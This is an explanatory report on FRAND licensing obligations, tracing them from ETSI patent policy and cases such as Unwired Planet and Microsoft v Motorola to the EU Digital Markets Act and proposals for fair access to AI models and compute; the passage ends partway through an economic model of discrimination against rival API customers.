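# FRAND obligations as a model for access to frontier AI models and compute

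## What does a FRAND promise oblige a patent holder to do?

FRAND stands for fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, the terms on which the owner of an input that other firms cannot avoid must let them use it. US lawyers usually write RAND, which means the same. Most FRAND obligations concern technical standards such as 5G and Wi-Fi. They begin as a promise from a patent owner to a standards body, an organisation whose members agree on such standards. The European Union has since written a similar duty into the Digital Markets Act, its law on large online platforms.

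The promise addresses manufacturers' dependence on patented technology once it is part of a standard. A patent that any product complying with the standard must use is a standard-essential patent, and a company that makes such products is an implementer. While engineers are still choosing the technology for a standard, competition between rival inventions limits what any one owner can charge. Once implementers have designed chips, phones and networks around the finished standard, the alternatives are no longer practical. As Atik describes in *The FRAND Ceremony and the Engagement of Article 102 TFEU*, the patent owner can then demand a royalty that reflects the value of the whole standard, which is greater than the value of the invention.

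Artificial intelligence is comparable because many companies now build on inputs that a few suppliers control. One input is the foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, on which developers build many applications. Customers often use it through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider's model. Another input is compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run models, which companies often rent through the cloud. A firm that has tuned its product to one supplier's model or cloud is in roughly the same position as a phone maker tied to a standard, and the supplier may also sell a rival product. The firm is less dependent on the supplier if it can use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run it on their own machines. A patent licence is also easier to grant than access to a model,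 because permission uses no chips or electricity.

The wording of the promise comes from US antitrust law. *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy*, by Pocknell and Djavaherian, traces it to the 1940s and 1950s, when US courts ordered companies that had used patents to suppress competition to license all applicants at reasonable royalties. The American National Standards Institute turned this penalty for past abuse into a promise that patent owners made in advance. It required licences on reasonable terms from 1959 and added a ban on unfair discrimination in 1970.

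### From disclosure to undertaking

Most FRAND litigation arises from the version of the promise used by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body founded in 1988. The procedure in its patent policy (ETSI, 2022) starts with disclosure. Under clause 4.1, each member must use reasonable endeavours to tell ETSI in good time about patents that may be essential, particularly when the member is proposing the technology, but it need not search its portfolio. A patent is essential only if it is technically impossible to make or operate compliant equipment without infringing it. A patent on the cheapest way of meeting the standard therefore does not qualify if a more expensive alternative exists.

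ETSI's Director-General then asks the owner to give a written undertaking within three months. Under clause 6.1 the owner states that it is "prepared to grant irrevocable licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. The licences must cover making, selling, repairing and using equipment that follows the standard. An owner may insist that licensees license their own essential patents in return. The undertaking is irrevocable and binds any later buyer of the patent.

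ETSI's policy contains no royalty formula and does not define "fair". ETSI has said publicly that it leaves licence terms to the companies and takes no position on how the policy should be interpreted.

An owner can also refuse to give the undertaking. ETSI's declaration form includes a box for refusing, and Fröhlich (2007), then ETSI's legal affairs director, told a symposium in Beijing that owners were free to do so. ETSI cannot compel a licence, but it can change the standard or stop work on it. If the owner refuses before publication, ETSI's General Assembly looks for a viable alternative technology. If it finds none, work on the standard stops while the Director-General asks the owner to reconsider. After publication the choices are worse, because companies have already invested. The General Assembly can vote to have the standard rewritten to avoid the patent. If that vote fails, ETSI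 tries mediation, and as a last resort asks the European Commission what to do, which may include withdrawing recognition from the standard.

Membership adds few duties to these. A member must disclose, use ETSI's forms and explain a refusal in writing. Clause 14 treats any violation of the policy as a breach of the member's obligations to ETSI and lets the General Assembly decide "the action to be taken, if any". The clause doesn't mention fines or automatic suspension, and decisions on implementing the policy need 71% of the members' weighted votes. The members voting on a sanction may be the offender's customers, suppliers or licensing partners. A member that gives the undertaking and then overcharges faces a far greater risk from a court than from ETSI.

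### The stricter policy of 1993

In March 1993, ETSI tried to make licensing a condition of membership by approving a policy under which members had to license their essential patents by default. According to Schindler (2024), in *The truth about the creation of the ETSI IPR policy*, a member could exempt a patent only by naming it within 180 days of the publication of a standard's work programme, a description of at most half a page. Mossoff (2023), in *Patent Injunctions and the FRAND Commitment*, lists the other terms that patent owners disliked. Owners had to state a maximum royalty before ETSI adopted the standard, any licensee could claim the better terms another licensee had obtained, and owners gave up injunctions, the court orders that stop an infringer from selling its product.

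An earlier draft of the policy, ETSI's *Intellectual Property Policy and Procedures* (1991), also included a sanction for breach. A member that broke its undertaking would have lost its claim to licences from the other members, who could have terminated existing licences on 90 days' notice. It would have risked losing access to their essential patents without a court having to set a penalty. The closest provision in the current policy is the optional reciprocity condition in clause 6.1.

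ETSI's 1993 policy never took effect. Apple, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Philips objected, and Mossoff counts 12 to 14 letters from members threatening to leave. An American trade association complained to the European Commission, and the US government sided with the patent owners. Tech Monitor reported at the time that 88% of members supported the motion to reject the policy. In November 1994 ETSI adopted its present approach, in which patent owners decide for each standard whether to make the FRAND promise.

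Lawyers still disagree about what the retreat means. Mossoff, who defends the patent owners' position, argues that ETSI considered a ban on injunctions and removed it, so the FRAND promise cannot imply one. Pocknell and Djavaherian, who favour a demanding reading of FRAND, say that the main dispute was over making members commit in advance, and that the Commission accepted the 1994 text only on the understanding that it would follow the competition principles the Commission had set out in 1992. Mossoff's inference is sound on injunctions, since the present policy has no rule against them, but it does little to settle what "fair" or "reasonable" requires, because the 1994 text left both words undefined.

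### Enforcing the promise in court

An implementer has two legal routes, and one is contract law. The owner makes its promise to ETSI, so the implementer is not a party to the contract, but French law governs ETSI's policy and allows two parties to create rights for a third. In *Unwired Planet v Huawei* in 2017, the English High Court considered several theories of French law and, Atik reports, found the promise enforceable under any of them. An implementer can therefore use the promise as a defence when an owner sues for infringement, or ask a court to declare what FRAND terms would be.

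The other route is competition law. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and the owner of a patent with no substitute will often hold one. Atik argues that this provision can oblige an owner to license even if it never promised to. The precedent is *Magill* (1995), in which the EU's Court of Justice upheld an order that broadcasters in Ireland license their programme listings to the publisher of a rival television guide. On that view, an owner that ticks the refusal box on ETSI's form can still be obliged to license. The argument goes further than the patent cases, in which, Atik concedes, EU courts and the Commission presume that the owner has made a declaration. US antitrust law offers less help because it has largely retreated from duties to share essential facilities.

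### Putting a number on "reasonable"

*Microsoft v Motorola*, which a federal court in Seattle decided in 2013, shows how widely two readings of a reasonable royalty can differ. Motorola held patents essential to the Wi-Fi standard, 802.11, and to the video compression standard H.264, and had promised the standards bodies that it would license them on RAND terms. In October 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of the finished product for each of the two portfolios, or about $4.50 per portfolio on a $199 Xbox. Microsoft sued for breach of contract.

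Judge James Robart asked what the two companies would have agreed to in a negotiation in which both took the RAND promise into account. The answer depended on how much Motorola's patents contributed to each standard, how much the standard contributed to the console, and what other patent owners might charge. If 45 patent owners each charged 2.25% of the product's price, their royalties would exceed the whole price, a problem known as royalty stacking.

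For H.264 the judge had a good benchmark, a patent pool in which many owners license their patents together at published rates. If Motorola had joined, its share would have been about 0.185 cents a unit. Pool members also get access to each other's patents. The judge valued that access at twice the royalty, so he tripled the 0.185 cents to get 0.555 cents a unit.

For Wi-Fi he averaged three figures to get 3.471 cents. A smaller patent pool, treated in the same way, gave 6.114 cents. Evidence from the chipmaker Marvell pointed to about 1% of the price of a $3 to $4 chip, or 3.5 cents at the midpoint. The low end of a consultancy's valuation for Motorola was 0.8 cents.

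Motorola's demand of $4.50 was thus about 130 times the court's rate for Wi-Fi and 800 times its rate for H.264. The judge also set upper bounds of roughly 16 cents for H.264 and 19.5 cents for Wi-Fi. Mossoff notes that the top of the acceptable range was about thirty times the bottom for H.264 and twenty-four times for Wi-Fi. A wide range of royalties can therefore be reasonable, but $4.50 was more than twenty times the upper bound for either portfolio. A jury later found that Motorola had broken its promise and awarded about $14.5 million.

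Other courts have accepted prices much nearer to what Motorola wanted. In *HTC v Ericsson* a Texas court found market evidence for Ericsson's rates of $2.50 per 4G device, or 1% of the device's price with a floor of $1 and a cap of $4, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2021. The portfolios differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. But FRAND does not rule out charging a share of the device's price, and the outcome depends heavily on which existing licences a court accepts as evidence.

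### What non-discrimination means

The leading authority on the third part of the promise, non-discrimination, is the UK Supreme Court's 2020 judgment in *Unwired Planet v Huawei*. Unwired Planet, which had acquired telecoms patents from Ericsson, had licensed Samsung at a low rate. Huawei argued that non-discrimination entitled it to the same rate, but the court disagreed. It held that an owner must make a FRAND licence available to implementers generally, on terms that reflect the value of the patents and do not depend on who the licensee is. The owner may still give one customer a discount without owing it to all. In a passage that Mossoff quotes, the court said that a "hard-edged" duty would have needed "far clearer language". The judges also relied on the fact that ETSI had considered a right to the most favourable earlier terms and dropped it.

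The Supreme Court's reading makes commercial sense, since an owner may cut its price to win a first licensee or to raise cash quickly. But under this reading a smaller company can insist on a fair rate and still have to compete with a larger rival that pays less. Pocknell and Djavaherian find from the records of the early 1990s that payments were meant not to differ materially between licensees, above all to protect small and medium-sized companies.

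A related dispute concerns who may demand a licence. Pocknell and Djavaherian conclude that ETSI's participants meant every user of a standard to qualify, including makers of components. But Ruud Peters, a former Philips executive who sat on ETSI's patent committee from 1989 to 1994, remembers no discussion of extending the promise beyond complete devices, according to Schindler, writing for the patent licensor Sisvel. Clause 6.1 gives licensees the right to sell "equipment", which the policy defines as systems or devices fully conforming to a standard. It mentions components only as something a licensee may make or have made for its own manufacturing. That wording favours Peters's account, though the case for wider access also rests on competition law.

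### Hold-up and hold-out

Patent owners and the companies that use their patents can each exploit the other. In hold-up, an owner uses others' dependence on its patent to extract excessive terms, usually by threatening an injunction. A manufacturer facing the loss of a whole product line may pay far more than the patent is worth. During its dispute with Motorola, Microsoft moved a distribution centre out of Germany to avoid the risk of an injunction. The phone makers Oppo and OnePlus stopped selling in Germany in 2022 after Nokia sued them there.

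Hold-out is when an implementer stalls to avoid paying for patented technology it uses. The implementer already has the technology because the standard is public, and if the worst outcome is a court order to pay the ordinary royalty some years late, it loses little by delaying. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found that Asus had used licensing objections to stall Philips, and granted an injunction. Mossoff also cites a 2020 trial in Texas at which lawyers for the patent owner Optis told the jury that Apple's internal documents described a preference for a "license as adjudicated", which the lawyers said meant waiting to be sued.

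These cases, which advocates picked, do not establish how common either practice is. Fröhlich said in 2007 that owners abused power created by a standard "very rarely". Remedies for one practice also encourage the other, since making injunctions easier to get strengthens the owner's threat and banning them rewards the implementer that waits.

The Court of Justice tried to discipline both sides in *Huawei v ZTE* (2015). An owner that has given a FRAND undertaking and holds a dominant position can seek an injunction without breaching Article 102 if the parties go through a sequence of steps:

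1. The owner tells the implementer which patent it is infringing, and how.
2. The implementer states that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, giving the royalty and the way it calculated the figure.
4. The implementer replies promptly and in good faith. If it rejects the offer, it makes a written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, an implementer already using the patent provides security for payment, such as a bank guarantee or a deposit.

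The patent owner and the implementer may then agree to let an independent third party set the royalty. An owner that skips its steps risks a finding of abuse, and an implementer that stalls loses its protection against an injunction. The judgment sets rules for how the companies negotiate but gives no method for calculating a price, so they can complete every step and be no closer to agreeing on one. Courts in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have since granted injunctions where they thought the implementer was deliberately delaying.

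### Recent attempts at reform

In April 2023, the European Commission proposed moving part of this work out of the courts. According to the European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*, the EU's intellectual property office would have kept a register of essential patents, checked whether they really were essential, and run a conciliation procedure to determine FRAND terms. Parliament backed the plan in February 2024 by 454 votes to 83, but member states did not agree a position. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, seeing "no foreseeable agreement" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU drops standard essential patent reform plans*). Parliament has asked the Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal.

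Britain has also declined to legislate. C4IP (2026), an American advocacy group that welcomed the decision, reported in October that the UK government had rejected compulsory patent disclosures, a new court track for setting rates, and limits on injunctions.

English judges, meanwhile, have widened their own role. Tesla needs licences from many patent owners to sell cars with 5G in Britain. Avanci, a licensing agent, sells a single licence covering some 170,000 patents from about 65 of these owners. It owns none of the patents and has made no promise to ETSI. Tesla considers the fee too high and asked the High Court to declare a lower one, suing Avanci and InterDigital, one of the owners. Two courts rejected the claim, but on 27 July 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously revived it in *Tesla, Inc and another (Appellants) v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026). The judges found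 nothing in the wording of the FRAND promise to suggest that it lapses when owners license jointly through an agent. They held that Tesla had a real prospect of showing that only a licence to the whole platform, at a FRAND rate, would satisfy the promise.

The UK Supreme Court's ruling allows Tesla's case to go to trial but does not set a price. Richter (2026), in *UK Supreme Court hands Tesla landmark win*, calls it the first decision outside China to confirm that a court can set a FRAND rate for a global patent pool. ip fray's *Tesla wins UK Supreme Court appeal against InterDigital & Avanci* condemns it as "reckless judicial imperialism". The judges accepted that litigants would shop for a favourable court, and called this an inherent consequence of ETSI's system, which leaves national courts to resolve disputes over worldwide terms.

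## How did the EU turn FRAND into a duty for digital platforms?

Patent owners make the FRAND promise voluntarily. Large online platforms had made no such promise, so the EU could get FRAND terms from them only by imposing those terms. In *A FRAND Regime for Dominant Digital Platforms* (2019), Mathew Heim and Igor Nikolic proposed doing this for dominant platforms. They pointed out that the EU already required FRAND access outside patent licensing, in competition cases and industry-specific regulation.

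The Digital Markets Act, which entered into force in November 2022, imposes the duty on gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission has designated as controlling an important gateway between businesses and users. The Act presumes that a company qualifies if it has either an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Each designation names particular services, which must belong to one of the ten kinds of core platform service that the Act lists. According to the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), by April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) with a total of 23 designated services.

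A gatekeeper cannot opt out of its FRAND duty under the Digital Markets Act. It must comply within six months of designation, or the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission (2026) fined Google in July 2026 for breaching other parts of the Act and gave it 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. ETSI has no comparable power over a member that overcharges.

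### What Article 6(12) requires

The Act's most general FRAND clause, Article 6(12), covers app stores, search engines and social networks. Of the 23 services the Commission had designated by April 2026, seven fall into these categories: Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. The clause does not cover Amazon's marketplace, YouTube or WhatsApp, which are also designated.

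For the seven services, the gatekeeper must publish FRAND "general conditions of access" and apply them to business users, such as app developers. Publication avoids one problem in patent licensing, where an implementer often cannot see what its rivals pay. The conditions must include a way to settle disputes out of court. Recital 62, which explains the clause, adds that this procedure should be based in the EU, impartial, independent and free for the business user, who can still sue.

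The recital also includes a test of unfairness, which ETSI's policy lacks. A price or condition is unfair if it creates an imbalance between the rights and obligations of business users, or gives the gatekeeper an advantage out of proportion to the service it provides. It is also unfair if it disadvantages business users that offer the same kind of service as the gatekeeper. An app store fee that burdens independent music apps but not the store owner's own music app could be unfair on that last ground.

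The recital suggests judging an app store's terms by comparing them with what other stores charge, what the same store charges for similar services or to other types of user, what it charges in other regions, and the terms it gives its own services. The usefulness of these comparisons depends on the market they are drawn from. Apple and Google both had a standard commission of 30% for years, so comparing one with the other would have shown little about whether 30% was fair.

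The recital also limits the duty by stating that it "should not establish an access right". If a store rejects an app, the developer can argue that the store's rules are unfair or that the store applied them unequally, but it cannot demand admission as such. An implementer is in a stronger position once a patent owner has given the FRAND undertaking.

The European Commission had issued no decision under Article 6(12) by the April 2026 review. It had opened seven investigations into possible breaches of the Act, and two had ended in fines. Meta was fined over consent to combining personal data, and Apple over restrictions on telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. An investigation that does concern FRAND access began in November 2025 and was still open in April. It examines Google's practice of demoting news publishers' pages in search results when they carry material from commercial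 partners.

The Commission relies mainly on what it calls regulatory dialogue, meaning continuing talks with gatekeepers and the businesses that depend on them. It concedes that some gatekeepers have complied in ways that may delay the Act's effects. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies the review, records respondents' complaints that enforcement was too slow or incomplete. The review's evidence of success, such as new app stores and more than 40 companies using data-portability tools, comes mostly from duties other than Article 6(12) and does not show that this article has changed a price.

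### A price for Google's search data

Article 6(11) is much narrower, and the Commission has specified it in far more detail. It obliges a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rival search engines, on FRAND terms, anonymised data about what people search for, which results they see and in what order, and what they click. Search engines use this data to improve their rankings, and small ones rarely see unusual queries. As *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) notes, Google is the only company designated for a search engine.

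Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. One company took a licence, and it bought only a small sample, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, a trade-press account of the Commission's full decision. After two years of talks, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google had to do, and on 16 July 2026 it adopted binding measures. The table compares these measures with Google's offer.

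| | Google's offer | The Commission's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible buyers | Search engines, excluding AI chatbots | Search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web |
| Delivery | Quarterly, with data 4.5 months old on average | Daily, with data at least seven days old |
| Test for rare queries | At least 30 signed-in users typed the identical query | More than 50 signed-in users searched for each name, number or word in the query |
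| Share of unique queries the test removes | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Longest period of access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries, rising with the buyer's revenue | Incremental cost plus a capped return |

Google priced a full quarter's data for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. PPC Land reports that Google defended these prices by pointing to patent licensing. Google argued that FRAND allows a range of commercial outcomes, which depend on the value of what the owner licenses and not on the owner's costs. This approach does little to narrow the price, since the highest estimates in Google's own modelling reached $20 billion to $25 billion. Potential buyers replied that the data was a by-product of people's searches and that a price based on value would reward Google for hold-up.

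The Commission sided mostly with the buyers. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google can charge the incremental cost of preparing, storing and transmitting the data for others. It can add a return on the extra capital this takes, up to its weighted average cost of capital, the average return its lenders and shareholders require. It cannot include general overheads, legal disputes or past investment in collecting the data.

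Each buyer pays a fixed fee for one-off costs and a variable fee for recurring ones. Buyers split the shared costs equally. If preparing the dataset cost €2 million and Google expected ten buyers, each would owe €200,000 for that item, and a company joining later would pay the same. An equal split is simple to check, but it burdens small search engines more than large ones.

In exceptional circumstances, Google can add a further margin, no higher than the operating margin of its search business. This applies, for example, when the buyer itself meets the size thresholds for a gatekeeper, or when there is proof that Google cannot recover the cost of collecting the data from its own use of it. Small and medium-sized companies never pay the extra margin. The largest buyers may therefore pay more than small ones under the search data measures, and the reasons for any difference are public. Non-discrimination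 worked differently in *Unwired Planet*, where Huawei could not insist on the low rate that Samsung had obtained.

Pricing at cost is easier to defend for search data than for patents. Google has to collect the data anyway to run a profitable search engine, so it still has a reason to collect it if rivals pay only the cost of copying. An inventor who could charge only the cost of drawing up a licence would never recover the cost of the research. The July decision shows that a regulator can turn "reasonable" into a formula, but the formula works only if the owner earns back its investment elsewhere.

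Google had to submit its cost estimates by September 2026 and must present its final prices by January 2027, so rivals will not know what prices the formula produces until then. Sharing starts the same month, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

### Who can have the data, and for what

A buyer must offer a search engine in the EU and have had at least 50,000 average monthly users there over the past year. It must also have operated in the EU for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. Google wanted a higher minimum number of users. The Commission admits that its thresholds will exclude some genuine newcomers.

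The most important question for the AI market was whether AI chatbots count as search engines. Google argued that they are virtual assistants, a separate category in the Act. The Commission replied that the legal definition covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the answer takes. It reasoned that such a chatbot has two parts, a language model that writes the answer and a search component that finds current information on the web. The search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages as an ordinary search engine does.

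Under the same division, a chatbot company can use the data to improve its search component, including the retrieval of web pages on which the chatbot bases its answers. It cannot use the data to train the underlying general-purpose model, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. It must keep the data in an environment separate from its other datasets and delete it after 13 months.

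An independent auditor must confirm that a buyer has adequate safeguards before the buyer receives any data. Further audits follow within six months of the buyer starting to process the data and every year after that, and the Commission can order extra ones. Google can also turn away companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data-protection risk. For other threats to public security, it can ask the Commission for an exemption.

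### Google's privacy objection

Google's main objection was that the data would expose its users. It argued that the law requires data to be practically impossible to trace to a person before it is shared, and that a contract cannot make up for data that fails this standard. In April 2026 it told journalists that its security team had taken less than two hours to identify people by name from queries in the format the Commission was then proposing. Some of those queries revealed sensitive details such as a pregnancy.

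Under the Commission's method, Google removes account names, internet addresses and exact times, drops queries containing rare terms, and groups users so that at least 1,000 share the same location, language and device type. Contracts and audits cover the remaining risk. The Commission responded that Google's test had used 10 to 15 engineers as well as outside experts, had left out the security controls that buyers must have, and had relied on worst-case queries. In its view, Google had not shown that an attacker could find a chosen person's searches or identify users in large numbers.

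Neither side's tests settle the matter. Google tested an April draft that put users in groups of 50, so its result does not carry over directly to the final rules. The Commission's experts reviewed the five most sensitive of 30,000 reconstructed search sessions and found none that directly identified anyone. But their report put the chance of correctly linking very similar queries in groups of 5,000 at 20%, when it was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not affect its findings. The second layer also depends on buyers keeping to their contracts, and Google doubts that anyone could reliably detect a buyer that secretly re-identified people.

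Google's campaign against the measures did not help its case. PPC Land reports that Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation and confirmed paying several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every contribution on its merits.

### The WhatsApp order

The European Commission turned to general competition law when Meta adopted a policy barring rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. It opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. The Commission reports that it sent Meta a second set of charges in April 2026, with the aim of imposing interim measures (temporary orders made while a case continues). It ordered Meta to readmit the assistants free of charge.

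WhatsApp is designated under the Digital Markets Act as a messaging service, a type of service that Article 6(12) does not cover. The Act requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services, but that duty does not extend to letting AI companies reach customers inside WhatsApp. Competition law is not limited to a list of services, so the Commission could use it to fill this gap, but it must make a case against each company, including evidence that the company is dominant. The WhatsApp order also set the price at zero, whereas the search data decision lets Google recover its costs.

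Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act also requires gatekeepers to give other companies free access to the features of their operating systems. On the day of the search data decision, the Commission used that article to order Google to open Android to rival AI assistants. From July 2027 people will be able to start a rival assistant by voice and have it carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a taxi.

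### Cloud computing

Cloud computing is one of the Act's ten kinds of core platform service, but none of the 23 services designated by April 2026 was a cloud service. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU. Neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds, so to designate them the Commission must use other evidence to show that they are important gateways with an entrenched position.

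The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites as evidence that customers find it costly to switch, that Amazon and Microsoft have invested far more than their competitors, and that their AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud. Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) reported on 2 October that the Commission planned to adopt the designations in November, though the decision was still in draft. Amazon and Microsoft would have six months from designation to comply.

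The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, welcomed the Commission's preliminary view. In *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, its European director accuses the two companies of using their dominance to "lock in customers, lock out competitors". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank partly funded by industry, opposes designation. It argues that the Commission needs evidence for its prediction that AI will entrench the leading clouds. It also says that the UK competition authority studied the same two companies in more depth and preferred voluntary commitments, and that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers switching between clouds.

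ICLE's demand for evidence is fair, since the designations rest partly on a forecast. The objection based on the Data Act is weaker when the concern is access, because the Act makes it easier to leave a cloud provider but does not oblige a provider to offer fair terms to a company that needs scarce AI chips.

Designation would not impose such a duty either, because Article 6(12) does not mention cloud services. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, published by Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, identifies which existing duties would help. It relies mainly on Article 6(6), which stops gatekeepers from restricting users who want to switch between services, and on rules about data and about tying products together. These would help customers combine or change clouds, but providers would still decide the price and supply of compute.

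The Commission can close that gap without a new law. Article 12 lets it use a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to extend a duty from some core platform services to others on the list. It must first carry out a market investigation and find practices that are unfair, or that shield a service from competition, in the same way as those the Act already addresses. Parliament or the member states can then block the measure within two months. The Commission started a suitable investigation alongside the two into AWS and Azure. It is examining whether the Act can deal effectively with unfair practices in the cloud (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). The investigation's report is due around May 2027.

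### AI models

The Commission cannot use Article 12 in the same way for foundation models, because they are not on the list of core platform services. Article 19 lets it investigate whether to add a new kind of service, but Parliament and the member states must both approve a legislative proposal to add one. The proposed regulation on standard-essential patents never won approval from both.

Some AI products already fall under the Act by other routes. Google's AI-written answers are part of Google Search, so rivals will receive data on how people use them. The Commission is also considering whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category the Act already lists. Designation would bring duties such as free interoperability, but Article 6(12) does not cover virtual assistants, so the Commission would need a delegated act to add FRAND terms. A model that a business rents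 through AWS or Azure might count as part of the cloud service. None of these routes clearly covers a developer that buys API access to a model from the company that trained it.

Many respondents to the European Commission's consultation wanted the Digital Markets Act to cover AI and cloud services fully, and a sizeable group asked for amendments. In April the Commission concluded that the Act was "fit for purpose" and did not need amending. It said that the Act's duties had applied for only two years, and that the existing tools could be used on AI inside designated services and on AI products that qualify for designation themselves. Competition law and other legislation, including the AI Act and the Data Act, would cover the remaining issues, it said.

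The short record is a good reason to leave the existing duties unchanged, but it matters less to the question of adding AI models, because two years of regulating app stores and social networks provide little evidence of how model suppliers treat their customers. The WhatsApp case supports the Commission's view that competition law can cover AI where the Act does not, though in that case Meta controlled access to users rather than to a model. New AI access duties would need either a change to the Act or a separate law. The Commission's next scheduled review of the Act is in 2029.

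## What would a FRAND duty for AI models and compute require?

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic withdrew most of its Claude models from Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant relied on them. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to the *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which it issued before Cognition, another coding company, bought it. Other companies that host Claude could supply some capacity, but not enough to meet demand. Windsurf stopped offering the affected models to free users unless they brought their own Anthropic accounts, and it offered Google's Gemini at a discount as a substitute. It said it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity".

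Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of press reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that computing capacity was limited and Anthropic preferred to keep it for lasting partners. Critics point out that Anthropic also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe the decision as a dominant supplier using a "kill switch" on a competitor.

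Later events fit Anthropic's explanation better. The OpenAI deal collapsed, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and within days Windsurf's paying users had Claude again, even though Cognition also makes a coding agent that competes with Claude Code. But that explanation would not have been a good defence under a FRAND duty. The UK Supreme Court held in *Unwired Planet* that FRAND terms do not depend on who the licensee is, so a patent owner bound by a FRAND promise could not have refused Windsurf a licence because of its deal with a rival.

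### Which proposals use FRAND

The proposal that uses FRAND most directly is called Neutral Inference, inference being the running of a trained model to answer requests. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, set out three duties for a provider whose own products compete with its customers':

- **Quality parity.** Similar outside customers get speed, reliability and usage limits about as good as the provider's own products get.
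- **Routing transparency.** When the provider's assistant chooses an outside tool for a task, the provider records which tools were eligible, which one the assistant chose, and any commercial tie that influenced the choice.
- **FRAND terms.** Similar customers get non-discriminatory terms and a fast way to settle disputes.

In April, a longer paper with the same main title, *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), added a formal model and a fourth duty, on tiered access. Under its FRAND duty, a provider could still price strategically but could not charge rivals more than other customers or retaliate against customers that also use other suppliers.

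These duties would bind only providers that a regulator designates. Besanson's four criteria for designation are that customers depend heavily on the service, the provider competes with them, switching is difficult or expensive, and discrimination has been demonstrated, for example by a measured quality gap of more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four. But the paper acknowledges that nobody has measured these gaps systematically, and its figures for the two companies come from its own model. A regulator that relied on those figures would not have demonstrated discrimination.

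In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) draft a US statute that does not mention FRAND. It adapts a 1934 telecoms law to prohibit "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. It would also bar providers from charging customers for switching models, requiring them to buy unrelated products, or using their confidential business information to compete with them. Providers would have to publish their prices and quality-of-service policies.

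The draft statute is broader than Neutral Inference in that it covers every company that offers a foundation model, whatever its size. It is narrower than FRAND on price, because a provider that charged all its customers the same excessive price would comply. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but that is less certain than they suggest. The draft does not define "similarly situated", and Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was situated differently from its other customers.

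An earlier proposal does cover price levels. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, because training is expensive and each extra customer costs little to serve. They suggested that regulators might eventually have to treat the developers of these models like public utilities, with reasonable prices, minimum quality and equal access. They saw a smaller role for regulators in the market for less capable models, where they expected strong competition.

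### When worse service for rivals pays

A provider can handicap a rival without refusing to supply it, for example by answering its requests more slowly. Besanson's model shows when this is profitable. One provider sells API access to application developers and also runs an application that competes with theirs. Giving the rivals worse service moves some of their users to the provider's application, but it also drives away developers who pay for the API. The provider gives rivals worse service than its own application gets if

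αm·s_U[(1−s_U)+s] > pρη/q

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model service | 0.6 |
| m | Provider's profit margin on its own application | 0.4 |
| s_U | Market share of the provider's application | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival application | 0.1 |
| p | Price of API access | 0.1 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market | 0.5 |
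| η | Elasticity of entry: how strongly entry responds to the quality rivals receive | 0.5 |
| q | Quality of service that rivals receive, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 |

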